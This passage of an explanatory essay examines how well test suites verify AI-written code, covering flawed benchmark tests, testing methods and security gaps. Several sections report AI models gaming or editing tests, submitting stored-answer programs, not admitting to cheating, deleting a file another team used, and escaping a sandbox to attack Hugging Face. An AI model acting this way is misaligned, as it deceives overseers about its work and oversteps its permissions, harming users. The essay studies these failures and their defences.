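On the new tests, GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2% and ChatGPT's from 73.2% to 63.4%. Two open models scored higher than ChatGPT on the new tests, though neither had on the original ones. Across 26 models, the largest relative drop was 19.3% with one sampled program per task and 28.9% with a hundred.

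One of ChatGPT's wrong programs was supposed to return the values that two lists share, in increasing order. It sorted them correctly but then turned the result into a Python set, which doesn't preserve order. Small numbers often happen to come out of a set in increasing order, so the program passed the original tests, but it failed when both lists were [6, 8, 1].

Liu and colleagues also found defects in 18 of the 164 original reference solutions when they rewrote them. One was supposed to check whether a date was valid, but a missing pair of brackets made it reject the 31st of every month. None of the original tests used a date on the 31st.

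### Tests taken from real software projects

SWE-bench tasks require a *patch*, a change to the code of an existing project. The tests come from the change the project's developers originally made to fix the issue. Some should fail before the fix and pass after it, and the rest check that existing features still work. Developers write these tests to confirm their own fix, so a different fix that works equally well may fail them.

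Brown and colleagues found that unstable tests in SWE-bench Lite sometimes failed even on the original developers' fix. Removing the affected issues barely changed their overall results.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of a more carefully chosen set. In 2024, software engineers reviewed 1,699 SWE-bench tasks for OpenAI, which kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. The audit covered the 138 of those 500 that OpenAI's model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one.

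OpenAI found flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks it audited (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation, in 18.8% they checked for features that the task description didn't mention, and 5.1% had other problems. The audited tasks were not a random sample, because they were ones that a strong model kept failing, and such tasks are more likely than most to have unfair tests. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the full set of 500, which is a minimum because OpenAI did not audit the other 362.

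One task was to change how the Python tool pylint draws diagrams. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the task description, so a working patch that used any other name failed. Another task was to fix one bug in a mathematics library, but its tests also covered two others that the original developers had fixed at the same time.

Strict tests can also favour a model that has memorised the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it recalled from Django's release notes a parameter that the tests required but the task did not. A selector using those tests would choose a patch with that parameter over an equally good one with a different design.

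OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer set with harder tasks, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing the set. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. A team of AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, classed 200 as broken, and human engineers classed 249 as broken. The true number could be higher, because neither group reviewed the tasks the filter didn't flag.

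In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) looked only for tests that require details the task description leaves out. They gave each task's description and tests to two model judges and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. Both judges answered no for 23% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% in SWE-Bench Pro. On tasks with known labels, the two judges together caught 89% of the overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the tasks considered fine.

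A model then loosened the tests on flagged tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and 61% of 2,186 patches that had failed the original tests passed the looser ones. Some of these patches may still be wrong, because looser tests also accept more incorrect patches. When the model loosened the tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. The large difference between the two rates suggests that many of the rejected patches on flagged tasks were correct.

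Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, looked for the opposite error on the same benchmark: wrong patches that pass the tests. They had a model add tests for code that the existing tests never ran. The model also wrote plausible but wrong patches, and then tests to catch them. Of the 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, 2,184 (19.8%) failed the stronger suites. The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

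The added tests can be unfair too. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that Yu and colleagues initially found added tests tied to the original fix in 53 of the 500 tasks, and revised or removed them. Some tests in the final suite may still be disputed. For example, one task was to change how Django passes a password to a database program. The new test uses a password that isn't text, and 25 patches fail because they don't convert it. The original fix did convert it, but Yu and colleagues' summary of the task doesn't mention the conversion, so reviewers could disagree about whether the patches missed a case or the test checks an unstated detail.

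The two corrections change scores in opposite directions. Yu and colleagues took 16.6 points off the leading score, while accepting the patches that passed the loosened tests would raise a submission's score by as much as 12 points. The two errors could therefore roughly cancel in a benchmark score, even though many individual verdicts are wrong, but not for a selector, which has to decide about one patch at a time.

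### Measuring a suite before relying on it

The most direct way to check a test suite is to run it on programs known to be correct or wrong. This measures how often the suite passes wrong programs and how often it fails correct ones, but labelling the programs takes work, and models are not fully reliable at it. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), two researchers checked 15 patches that passed the tests but that models had labelled as wrong. One researcher agreed with the models on 10 patches and the other on 12.

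Developers should also confirm that the tests ran. *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes an automatic release check that reported a pass for about two weeks. In one run, a database wasn't ready, so the software ran neither of its two checks for false alarms and only six of its eight consistency checks. It counted violations only among the checks that had produced a result, so a check that never ran could not count against the release. The repaired version fails the release if fewer checks are completed than expected. A selector needs the same rule, or it may accept a candidate whose tests crashed before they started.

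*Line coverage* is the share of a program's lines that run during the tests. It can reveal code that no test reaches, but running a line doesn't show that its result is right. The faulty leap-year function has only one line of logic, so a single test gives it full coverage.

Liu and colleagues provide some evidence on how weak the link is. They built small suites that matched the full HumanEval+ suite in one respect, such as branch coverage, which counts each outcome of every condition. All the small suites included the original tests. A lower score means that the suite caught more wrong programs:

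| Test suite | Tests per task | GPT-4's score | ChatGPT's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| original HumanEval | 9.6 | 88.4% | 73.2% |
| same branch coverage as HumanEval+ | 11.3 | 86.0% | 71.3% |
| catches the same artificial bugs | 11.4 | 82.9% | 69.5% |
| catches the same wrong programs from other models | about 14 | 78.7% | 65.2% |
| full HumanEval+ | 764.1 | 76.2% | 63.4% |

The suite that matched the full suite's branch coverage had only about a fifth of its effect on GPT-4's score. A suite of 14 tests, chosen because they had caught other models' mistakes, had about four fifths of the effect of the full 764. Past failures are therefore a good source of tests, at least when a new model makes similar mistakes.

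The artificial bugs in the third row come from *mutation testing*. A tool makes many copies of a correct program, each with one small change, and runs the tests on all of them. The *mutation score* is the share of these changed copies, called mutants, that fail at least one test. Here is a correct version of the leap-year function:

```
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
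```

The table shows six possible mutants. The first suite tests 2023, 2024 and 2000, and the other two add 1900 and then 1800:

| Change to the program | Three tests | With 1900 | With 1900 and 1800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| first `==` becomes `!=` | caught | caught | caught |
| `and` becomes `or` | caught | caught | caught |
| `or` becomes `and` | caught | caught | caught |
| everything after `and` is missing | missed | caught | caught |
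| 400 becomes 200 | missed | missed | caught |
| 400 becomes 16 | missed | missed | missed |
| Mutation score | 3/6 = 50% | 4/6 = 67% | 5/6 = 83% |

The fourth mutant is the faulty function from the start of this section, so the missed mutants show which tests to add. No test can catch the last one, because a century year is divisible by 16 exactly when it is divisible by 400. Excluding this *equivalent mutant* would raise the final score to 5/5, or 100%. Unless someone recognises such mutants, they make a good suite look weaker than it is.

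Mutation testing works less well if the only program available is wrong. A tool that starts from the faulty one-line function would never produce a mutant that points to the century rule, because the rule isn't in the code. Mutation testing's advantage over coverage was also uneven in the experiment by Liu and colleagues. For 15 of the 17 weaker models they tested, the suite that matched the artificial bugs caught no more wrong programs than the one that matched branch coverage.

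Differential testing can also use a slow but trusted reference, like the brute-force programs described earlier. The faulty leap-year function is wrong for three years in every 400, so comparing it with the reference on 100 random years would find the mistake 53% of the time, and on 500 random years 98% of the time. Comparing them on every year from 1 to 400 would always find it. If the faulty function passed the existing suite, the developer can add one of the years it gets wrong as a new test.

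In a *property-based test*, someone states a rule that every correct output must obey, and a tool checks it on many generated inputs, without a second program. For example, any 400 consecutive years contain exactly 97 leap years. The faulty function gives 100, so it fails. But a function that places every leap year one year late also gives 97, so it passes.

| Method | Main cost | What it can't detect |
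|---|---|---|
| line coverage | one run of the suite | wrong results from lines that ran, and code that is missing |
| mutation testing | one run of the suite per mutant, and time to identify equivalent mutants | requirements that the original program leaves out |
| differential testing | a second program, and time to run it | mistakes that both programs share, and slowness on inputs too large for the reference |
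| property-based testing | someone has to find a useful rule, and often write an input generator | wrong outputs that obey the rule, and mistakes on inputs the tool never generates |

Computing time can matter even for a modest project. If a suite takes 30 seconds and the tool makes 500 mutants, running the suite on every mutant takes about four hours on a single machine.

### Security flaws

Functional tests usually run a program on ordinary inputs, while an attacker looks for unusual ones. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the example of a patch meant to fix an unsafe call to the operating system's command line. The patch added a length check and renamed some variables but kept the unsafe call. It passed the tests because they contained only harmless inputs.

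In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured how common this is. They built 450 tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities and asked six coding agents to write a function, a file or a larger part of a project. The task descriptions covered only what the code should do. Hidden functional tests then checked whether the code worked, and hidden security tests attacked the running program.

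Each agent passed the functional tests on between 73.6% and 91.3% of the tasks, but none wrote code that was both working and secure on more than 25.1%. GPT-5.6 Sol's programs worked on 89.1% of the tasks and were both working and secure on 24.7%. If a user had accepted all of its programs that passed the functional tests, 72% of them would have been vulnerable.

The rate for ordinary code is probably lower, because every task came from a place where real code had contained a vulnerability, and most were also selected in a way that favoured hard cases. But *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) reports a similar result on another set of tasks, where an agent using GPT-5.4 passed the functional tests on 93% of tasks and the security tests on 28%.

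In one task, Kimi-K3 had to write code that imports data from an uploaded archive of files in YAML, a text format for structured data. The model used the default loader, which lets a file specify what kinds of program objects to create, so an attacker could craft a file that creates dangerous ones. Kimi-K3 had written 33 checks of its own, and its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a safe loader and passed both suites.

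Drawing candidates from several models would help only if the selector could identify the secure ones. At least one of the six agents wrote a working and secure program for 44.0% of the tasks, compared with 25.1% for the best single agent. Neither functional tests nor grouping programs by their outputs can close this gap, because secure and insecure programs usually behave alike on ordinary inputs.

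A secure program and an insecure one may produce the same output even under attack. *DUALGAUGE* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025) shows two programs that return the same empty result when given an unsafe file path. One rejects the path at once, but the other tries to open the file and fails. To tell such programs apart, Patir and colleagues recorded what each one did while running and had a model judge the record, a step that comparing outputs does not require. The best of the ten models that wrote code directly, without agent tools, produced working Python for 38.6% of the tasks and code that was both working and secure for 14.8%.

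Wu and colleagues added one sentence to every task, asking for code free of plausible vulnerabilities. The share of programs that both worked and were secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with similar gains for two other models, but by only 1.1 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The functional scores barely changed.

The reminder did little to prevent code that reveals private data or lets an attacker make it contact a forbidden server. A careful programmer can add a missing bounds check without further instructions, but the code often doesn't show which data a user may see or which servers a program may contact. Someone has to decide these rules before anyone can write tests for them.

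## When passing the test replaces doing the task

The faulty leap-year function at least contained a rule about leap years. The next one also gives the right answers for 2023, 2024 and 2000, and it contains no rule at all:

```
def is_leap(year):
    answers = {2023: False, 2024: True, 2000: True}
    return answers.get(year, False)
```

The function looks up the three tested years and answers no for every other year. It is wrong for nearly a quarter of all years, including 1996, so testing it on ten random years would expose the error about 94% of the time. The same test would expose the function that omits the century rule only about 7% of the time.

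*Test gaming* means passing a test without doing the task the test was written to check. Researchers who train models usually call it reward hacking, because the test result serves as the model's reward. A model that has never seen the tests can write a program that passes by chance, such as one that guesses YES or NO and happens to match the Backspace example. A selector that draws many samples keeps these lucky programs because it checks only whether they pass. If developers train the model on test results, the model learns to write more of them.

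### How far selection can push

Selection can only choose from what the model already writes, and a formula limits how far that choice can depart from the model's usual output. Let p(y) be the probability that the model writes output y, and q(y) the probability that the selector submits it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between them:

D = Σ_y q(y) · log(q(y) / p(y))

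If the selector submits the highest-scoring of N candidates, then

D ≤ log N − (N − 1)/N

To derive this, suppose no two outputs have the same score, and rank them from 0 for the model's worst to 1 for its best. A single sample is equally likely to fall anywhere on that scale. The best of N samples has rank u with density N · u^(N−1), which is also the ratio q/p. Under that density, the average of log u is −1/N, so the average log ratio is log N − (N − 1)/N.

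With natural logarithms, N = 10 gives 2.30 − 0.90 = 1.40, and N = 10,000 gives 9.21 − 1.00 = 8.21. Selection therefore makes a typical submission about four times (e^1.40) as likely as before when N = 10, and about 3,700 times (e^8.21) as likely when N = 10,000.

When scores tie, the divergence is smaller than the formula gives, which is why *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) states the formula as an upper bound. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) includes an example whose divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, however many samples one draws. Pass-or-fail tests produce many ties. If a share s of a model's programs pass and the selector picks among them at random, the divergence is at most log(1/s). At AlphaCode's average pass rate of 0.73%, this bound is 4.9, whereas the formula gives 12.8 for a million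 samples.

Selecting the best of N samples can make any kind of program at most N times as likely to be submitted as it is to appear in a single sample. If a model writes a program with stored answers once in a million tries, the best of 10,000 samples will be such a program at most 1% of the time. This limit is less reassuring on a task the model can't solve, because programs with stored answers may be the only ones that pass.

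### Why training can go much further

Reinforcement learning changes the model, and each round of training builds on the last, whereas selection leaves the model's probabilities unchanged for the next task. Suppose each round doubles the odds that the model writes a program that games the test, starting from one in a million. The odds are about even after 20 rounds and about a thousand to one in favor after 30, when a single sample will almost always game the test. The model's divergence from its starting point approaches log 1,000,000, or 13.8, which is more than keeping the best of a million samples can produce. The model may also game tests on tasks it never trained on.

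*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) reports something close to this in models trained on LeetCode programming problems, which were tested with 16 responses to each of 353 problems not used in training. Models from one training set-up tried to game the test in 90 to 99% of responses, whether the problems were easy or hard. Successful gaming without a correct solution was about 30 percentage points more common on the hardest third of problems than on the easiest. On easy problems these models often wrote a working solution as well, so looking only at wrong programs would underestimate how often they tried to game the test. Training on these problems did not inevitably lead to this behaviour, since models from another set-up tried to game the test in only 0.19% of responses on the hardest third.

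Training can't reward a trick the model never tries. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes many attempts to induce reward hacking through reinforcement learning, mainly in Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models learned it very slowly, if at all, unless they were prompted to look for exploits.

A model that learns to game tests may not behave worse on other tasks. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes an August 2026 study in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find. The model gamed graded tasks, but elsewhere it was no worse than the ordinary model unless the prompt said it would be graded and the set-up made the grader visible.

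### Tests that contradict the task

Gaming is hard to measure because a gamed program and a correct one both pass the tests. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem in *ImpossibleBench* by deliberately making the tests wrong. They had a model alter the tests for tasks from LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench Verified so that the tests contradicted the task descriptions. One version changed a single expected output, and the other included a test that required two incompatible results. A program that follows the description must fail these tests, so they counted every pass as gaming.

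For the SWE-bench tasks, they also ran the original developers' fix and an empty patch against the altered tests, and discarded any test that either one passed. This left 349 tasks in each version. They did not run this check on the 103 LiveCodeBench problems, which came without standard solutions.

The prompt told the models to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test looked wrong. GPT-5 nevertheless passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered output and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On LiveCodeBench problems with one altered output, the figure was only 2.9%. The rates depended heavily on the conditions, as these results from the versions with contradictory tests show:

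| Change | Tasks | Model | Gaming rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stricter instructions | LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| stricter instructions | LiveCodeBench | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
| stricter instructions | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| stricter instructions | SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| option to stop and report a bad task | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
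| option to stop and report a bad task | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |
| several submissions with feedback instead of one | SWE-bench | average of all models | 33% | 38% |

The effect in the last row is small, but it is a reason for caution about letting an agent retry until it passes. The extra attempts raised the pass rate on the original, fair tasks only from 80% to 83%.

A developer who hands over a test often does want the program to pass it, and a model could reasonably treat the test as the more precise statement of the task. For that reason, I would not put much weight on a high rate under the loosest prompt, whose instructions were to follow the description *and* pass all the tests. This reasoning applies much less to the strict prompt, which specified what to do when the description and the tests conflict.

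### Hard problems and newer models

Most real tasks are possible, so a model can also pass the test honestly. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested leading coding models on unseen problems, in an environment built so that the answers could not leak. Nearly every model looked for the answers anyway. The models concentrated these attempts on the hardest problems, and they differed in how often they tried and how far they went.

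Zhong and colleagues found the reverse, with more gaming on the impossible versions of easier tasks. The two studies measured different things. Every task in *ImpossibleBench* is impossible to do honestly, so a model scores only if its shortcut works, which is probably easier in code that it understands. Gui counted attempts at gaming on tasks that a model could also solve properly, and a model that has solved a problem has little need for a shortcut. Gui's set-up is closer to ordinary use, and more gaming on harder tasks is a problem for repeated sampling because people draw large samples mainly for hard problems.

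Gui argues that models learned the shortcut in training environments that leaked the answer, and that using it is not a sign of intelligence. The models' behaviour fits that explanation, but observing them after training can't establish how they learned the shortcut.

Recent models from some companies game far less on standard scenarios. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan published a benchmark with 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and repeated each variant five times. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* and Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, report the results:

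| Model | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The confidence intervals are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), so the order of the leading models could easily change. Gray Swan's definition also covers more than test gaming. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

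Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found in *EvilGenie* that Anthropic's newer reasoning models gamed their benchmark less than older ones did. They caution that the benchmark stayed the same while the models improved, so the gaming may now occur on harder tasks instead. Gui's results suggest that some of it does.

A low rate of gaming per sample can also become a high rate after selection. If a model solves a hard task in 1 of every 1,000 tries, games the test in 8 (0.8%), and every gamed program passes, only one in nine accepted programs does the task. Gray Swan's 0.8% comes from other tasks, so this example only illustrates how gaming can lower the precision ceiling.

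### Tests that the model cannot see or change

Held-out tests are the obvious defence, since an agent can't store answers to inputs it hasn't seen. Gabor and colleagues tried them on 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems. They withheld 30% of each problem's test cases, to a maximum of ten, gave the agent the rest, and ran the withheld cases afterwards.

On the 145 problems with fair tests, no program with stored answers passed every test. The hidden tests were less effective against what Gabor and colleagues call heuristic solutions, which work for many inputs without solving the general problem, such as a program that handles small inputs correctly and returns 0 for all large ones. Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 4, wrote six heuristic solutions that passed the visible tests, and three of them also passed the hidden tests because the inputs were too alike. Some genuine attempts at the general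 problem also failed, each on one hidden test, because they were slow or missed an edge case.

The other nine problems had unfair tests, for example because they accepted only one of several valid answers. Of the three agents in the study, one stored answers on two of these problems, another on three and the third on four. Nine problems give only rough rates, but on the problems with fair tests no agent stored answers more than 2.1% of the time. Overly strict tests can therefore not only reject correct programs but also leave gaming as the only way to pass, in which case the selector submits a program that gamed the tests.

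Hidden tests also have to stay hidden. If a system uses them to filter 10,000 candidates, they become part of the filter, and a program with a mistake they miss can survive as a false positive. If the system tells an agent which hidden tests failed and lets it try again, they gradually become visible tests. Developers therefore need a final set of tests that they don't use for training, feedback or selection. A selector can run such a set without a judge, but someone still has to supply the expected outputs.

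Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests from agents cut gaming to nearly zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original, fair tasks because they had lost useful information about what the code should do. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored performance on those tasks. This restriction helped most with models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which gamed mainly by editing tests, but it did not stop agents from writing programs to fit the particular tests they could read.

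Locking the tests takes little effort and still allows selection without a judge, so there is little reason to skip it. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) reports that hardening the environment cut the rate of exploits by 87.7% without reducing the number of correct results. But this protection works only if agents can't get around it. In July 2026, according to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped a sandbox that was supposed to keep them offline and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

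### Instructions and a way out

Clear instructions take almost no effort to add, and they can work very well on short problems. GPT-5's fall from 92% to 1% came from a prompt that told it to stop if a test contradicted the description, and not to shape the code around the tests. On the SWE-bench tasks, a similar change removed only 12 of 66 points. A developer who has tried a prompt on small exercises should measure its effect again on large projects.

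Strict wording can also backfire when used during training. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes a 2025 Anthropic study in which models that learned to game tests despite strong warnings became more deceptive in other ways. Models whose training prompts allowed the gaming showed much less of this deception. The proposed explanation is that a model learns more general misconduct when it breaks a rule to earn its reward than when it has permission. This concerns training prompts and is not a reason to drop the instruction when using the finished model.

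On SWE-bench, letting agents report an impossible task reduced gaming more than stricter wording did. An agent that found an error in the task could submit a short message asking for human help, which ended the run. GPT-5's gaming rate fell from 54% to 9%, with a fairly small drop in performance on the fair tasks. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Without such an option, an honest agent can only keep failing. Rogero (2026) notes in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck.

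This remedy again requires a person for some tasks, to decide whether the test is wrong or the agent gave up too easily. Repeated sampling could help, because a system can count the reports. If 60 of 100 candidates come with a report that a test contradicts the description, someone should check the test before the system submits any candidate that passed it.

### Reading the program that passed

Reading the accepted program fully reintroduces a judge. It is also the only one of these remedies that can catch a heuristic solution that every visible and hidden test has missed. For example, a judge would quickly reject the stored-answer function above.

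A model can read the programs instead of a person. In the *EvilGenie* experiment, GPT-5 caught every confirmed case on problems with fair tests and raised one false alarm, and adding held-out tests improved detection very little. But there were only 12 confirmed cases, and people checked only a sample of the programs that no automatic check had flagged, so they could have missed some.

Cheating on tests is much harder to detect in larger programs. Zhong and colleagues had two Claude models judge the records of runs that had gamed the tests. The judges caught 86 to 89% of cases on LiveCodeBench but only 42 to 65% on SWE-bench, where the programs are larger. In one case they missed, Claude Opus 4.1 had written code that contradicted the task and justified it as a way to stay compatible with older versions. The judge found this explanation reasonable.

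Asking the model that wrote a program whether it cheated is unreliable. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some models may have misunderstood what the rules allowed.

Someone who wants to know how often a model games its tests has to read the rejected candidates too, although someone who only wants a program to install can start with the one that passed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) how it first looked for gaming only among suspiciously high scores. When its staff read every run on the affected tasks, they found far more, because many attempts at gaming had failed.

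## What people still have to decide

Someone still has to write each test, even if a developer can lock it or hide it from an agent. Judge-free selection saves people from comparing thousands of candidates, but they have to make other decisions before any are generated.

Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, sees an opportunity in preparing answer keys and test cases in advance. With an answer key, anyone can check a competition answer at a glance, and good test cases spare a programmer the tedious work of reading code. The benefit grows with the number of candidates. If a developer spends ten hours writing tests that are then used to check a million programs, that comes to 0.036 seconds of human work per program. For one short program, reading the code would probably be quicker than writing tests.

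| Signal | What people no longer have to do | What they decide earlier | What should bring them back |
|---|---|---|---|
| given tests | compare programs | which inputs to test and what the outputs should be | candidates report that a test contradicts the task |
| agreement of outputs | work out the expected outputs | which inputs are valid | two large clusters follow different readings of the task |
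| majority vote | compare chains of reasoning | the answer format, and when two answers match | the vote is close |
| proof | check each step | the formal statement and the permitted axioms | two incompatible answers both pass |

The earlier decisions are still judgements, and people make them differently. Alperen Keles, who writes about software verification, doubts that two people would come up with exactly the same tests for one system. On Lean's public leaderboard for hard formalisation problems, anyone can propose a problem, but people review it carefully before adding it to the benchmark. Software then checks the solutions automatically.

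### Making an export faster

Suppose a company sells software to online shops, and each shop can export its orders as a spreadsheet. The product owner asks a coding agent to "make the export faster without breaking it".

For each order, the existing code searches the customer list from the top until it finds the matching customer ID. With 10,000 orders and 5,000 customers, this takes up to 50 million comparisons. One candidate indexes the customers by ID first, which reduces the work to roughly 15,000 steps.

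A selector can run both versions on last month's exports and compare the files. The old version supplies the expected outputs, so nobody has to write them.

A proof could show that both versions write the same file for any orders and customers, but only if no two customers share an ID. When two do, the old code uses the first match and the index keeps the last. A database query can find any duplicates, but the owner has to decide which customer's name belongs on the order.

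"Faster" is also ambiguous. Suppose that out of 100 exports, 95 take one second each and five take a minute each. One candidate program halves the time for the short exports, and another halves it for the long ones. The first has the lower median time (0.5 seconds against 1), but the second has the lower total (245 seconds against 347.5). A program can measure the median and the total, but the owner has to decide which matters more.

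| Part of the request | What a program can test | What a proof can cover | What only the owner can settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| speed | the time each version takes on past exports | a limit on the number of steps | which exports matter most, and how fast is fast enough |
| contents | whether the old and new files match | equal files for every input with unique IDs | whether to preserve mistakes in the old files |
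| order of rows | whether the order has changed | that the new order follows a stated rule | whether any shop relies on the old order |
| freshness | whether a new order appears in the next export | that every export reads current data | whether a stored copy from an hour ago is acceptable |

The owner may not think of these questions in advance, and sampling can help find them. If some candidates preserve the order of the rows and others don't, the system can show the owner one file of each kind.

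### Patches that pass the tests and fail review

The table doesn't show whether another programmer could understand and maintain the new code. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measures how often code that is hard to understand or maintain, or mistakes the tests missed, would keep a patch out of a project.

METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. They came from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified: scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 patches that AI agents had written for issues in these projects, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The agents used GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5.

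METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written a patch, though they may sometimes have guessed. The maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave a reason. METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents because a good patch normally includes tests.

Maintainers can also differ in their standards, so METR mixed in 47 patches that human developers had written for these issues. The projects had merged all of them, but the maintainers now accepted only 68%. METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68, so an agent with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%.

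Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the agents' patches that passed the tests. The gap below is the share of issues solved according to the tests minus the share solved according to the maintainers, averaged over the five models:

| Comparison | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| accepted patches, no adjustment | 34.9 |
| accepted patches, adjusted for the human baseline | 24.2 |
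| the same, scikit-learn only | 18.3 |
| the same, Sphinx only | 23.3 |
| the same, pytest only | 43.1 |

Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, so the differences between projects may only reflect how strict each reviewer was. The human baseline comes from just 47 patches, so the true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 80%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

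Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the issue or broke other code, and better tests could catch many of those. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Automatic style checks can enforce some conventions, but a maintainer has to judge whether a change makes the project harder to maintain.

The reasons for rejecting patches changed as models improved. Claude Opus 4 had barely more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its rejected patches passed the tests and failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality. A selector that relies on tests can't detect that improvement, because the patches pass either way.

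METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable patches. Each agent had one attempt, while a human developer can usually revise a patch after review. METR also expects better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study is more than a year old, so current models may do much better.

METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests, even though some tests are too strict. But when the maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 issues, they found valid patches for only one, and correcting for this barely changed the results.

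An earlier METR comparison, from 2025, tested one model on 18 harder tasks. The human patches for those tasks changed over 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the newer study. METR staff reviewed four of the model's patches that had passed the tests and found none ready to merge. Four patches are too few to estimate a rate, because even if a third of such patches were acceptable, all four would be rejected about one time in five.

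Maintainers can also make some of their judgements earlier, by writing marking criteria in advance. AI Beat (2026) describes FrontierCode, a benchmark from the AI company Cognition that tests whether a maintainer would merge a patch. More than 20 maintainers each spent over 40 hours building tasks and writing marking criteria. That effort can make sense for a benchmark that will assess many models, but few developers could spend 40 hours preparing to review an ordinary patch.

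### What experts checked after Lean

Experts can leave much more of the review to software when the mathematics is machine-checked. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions. Physicists have long used Yang–Mills theory to describe forces between particles, and mathematicians wanted a proof that its equations define a consistent theory.

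OpenAI asked five physicists, led by David Gross, to assess the proof. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they checked that the Lean code corresponded to the problem, and on 10 November they declared themselves satisfied. They accepted the result even though, they said, "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof.

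The Lean code has about a million lines. At ten seconds a line, one person would need about 2,800 hours to read it. As with Fermat's Last Theorem, a reader can check whether the code proves the right theorem by reading only the final statement and the definitions it depends on.

Writing those definitions takes far more expertise here, because the statement has to define a quantum field theory. One committee member, Michael Douglas, had worked on a similar problem. In *Formalization of QFT*, Douglas, Hoback and colleagues (2026) had used Lean to construct a much simpler theory, in which particles don't interact, and to prove that it satisfies a standard set of axioms.

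Douglas, Gross and the other committee members also objected in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind the proof. Mint reports that the proof builds on techniques the mathematician Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Scientific American describes similar complaints about attribution in OpenAI's mathematics. Lean can't settle these complaints because it checks whether a proof is valid, not who had the ideas.

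Lean also can't check whether the theorem is the one people wanted. OpenAI presented it as part of a Millennium Prize problem, and the committee agreed that it met the existence requirement. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist, disagrees in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*. He argues that the theorem shows only that some limit exists, without establishing the properties of that limit that the official description of the problem requires.

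The committee's view carries some weight because one of its members, Arthur Jaffe, wrote the official description of the prize problem with Edward Witten. The two sides disagree about what the problem requires, so neither needs to find an error in the million lines of code.

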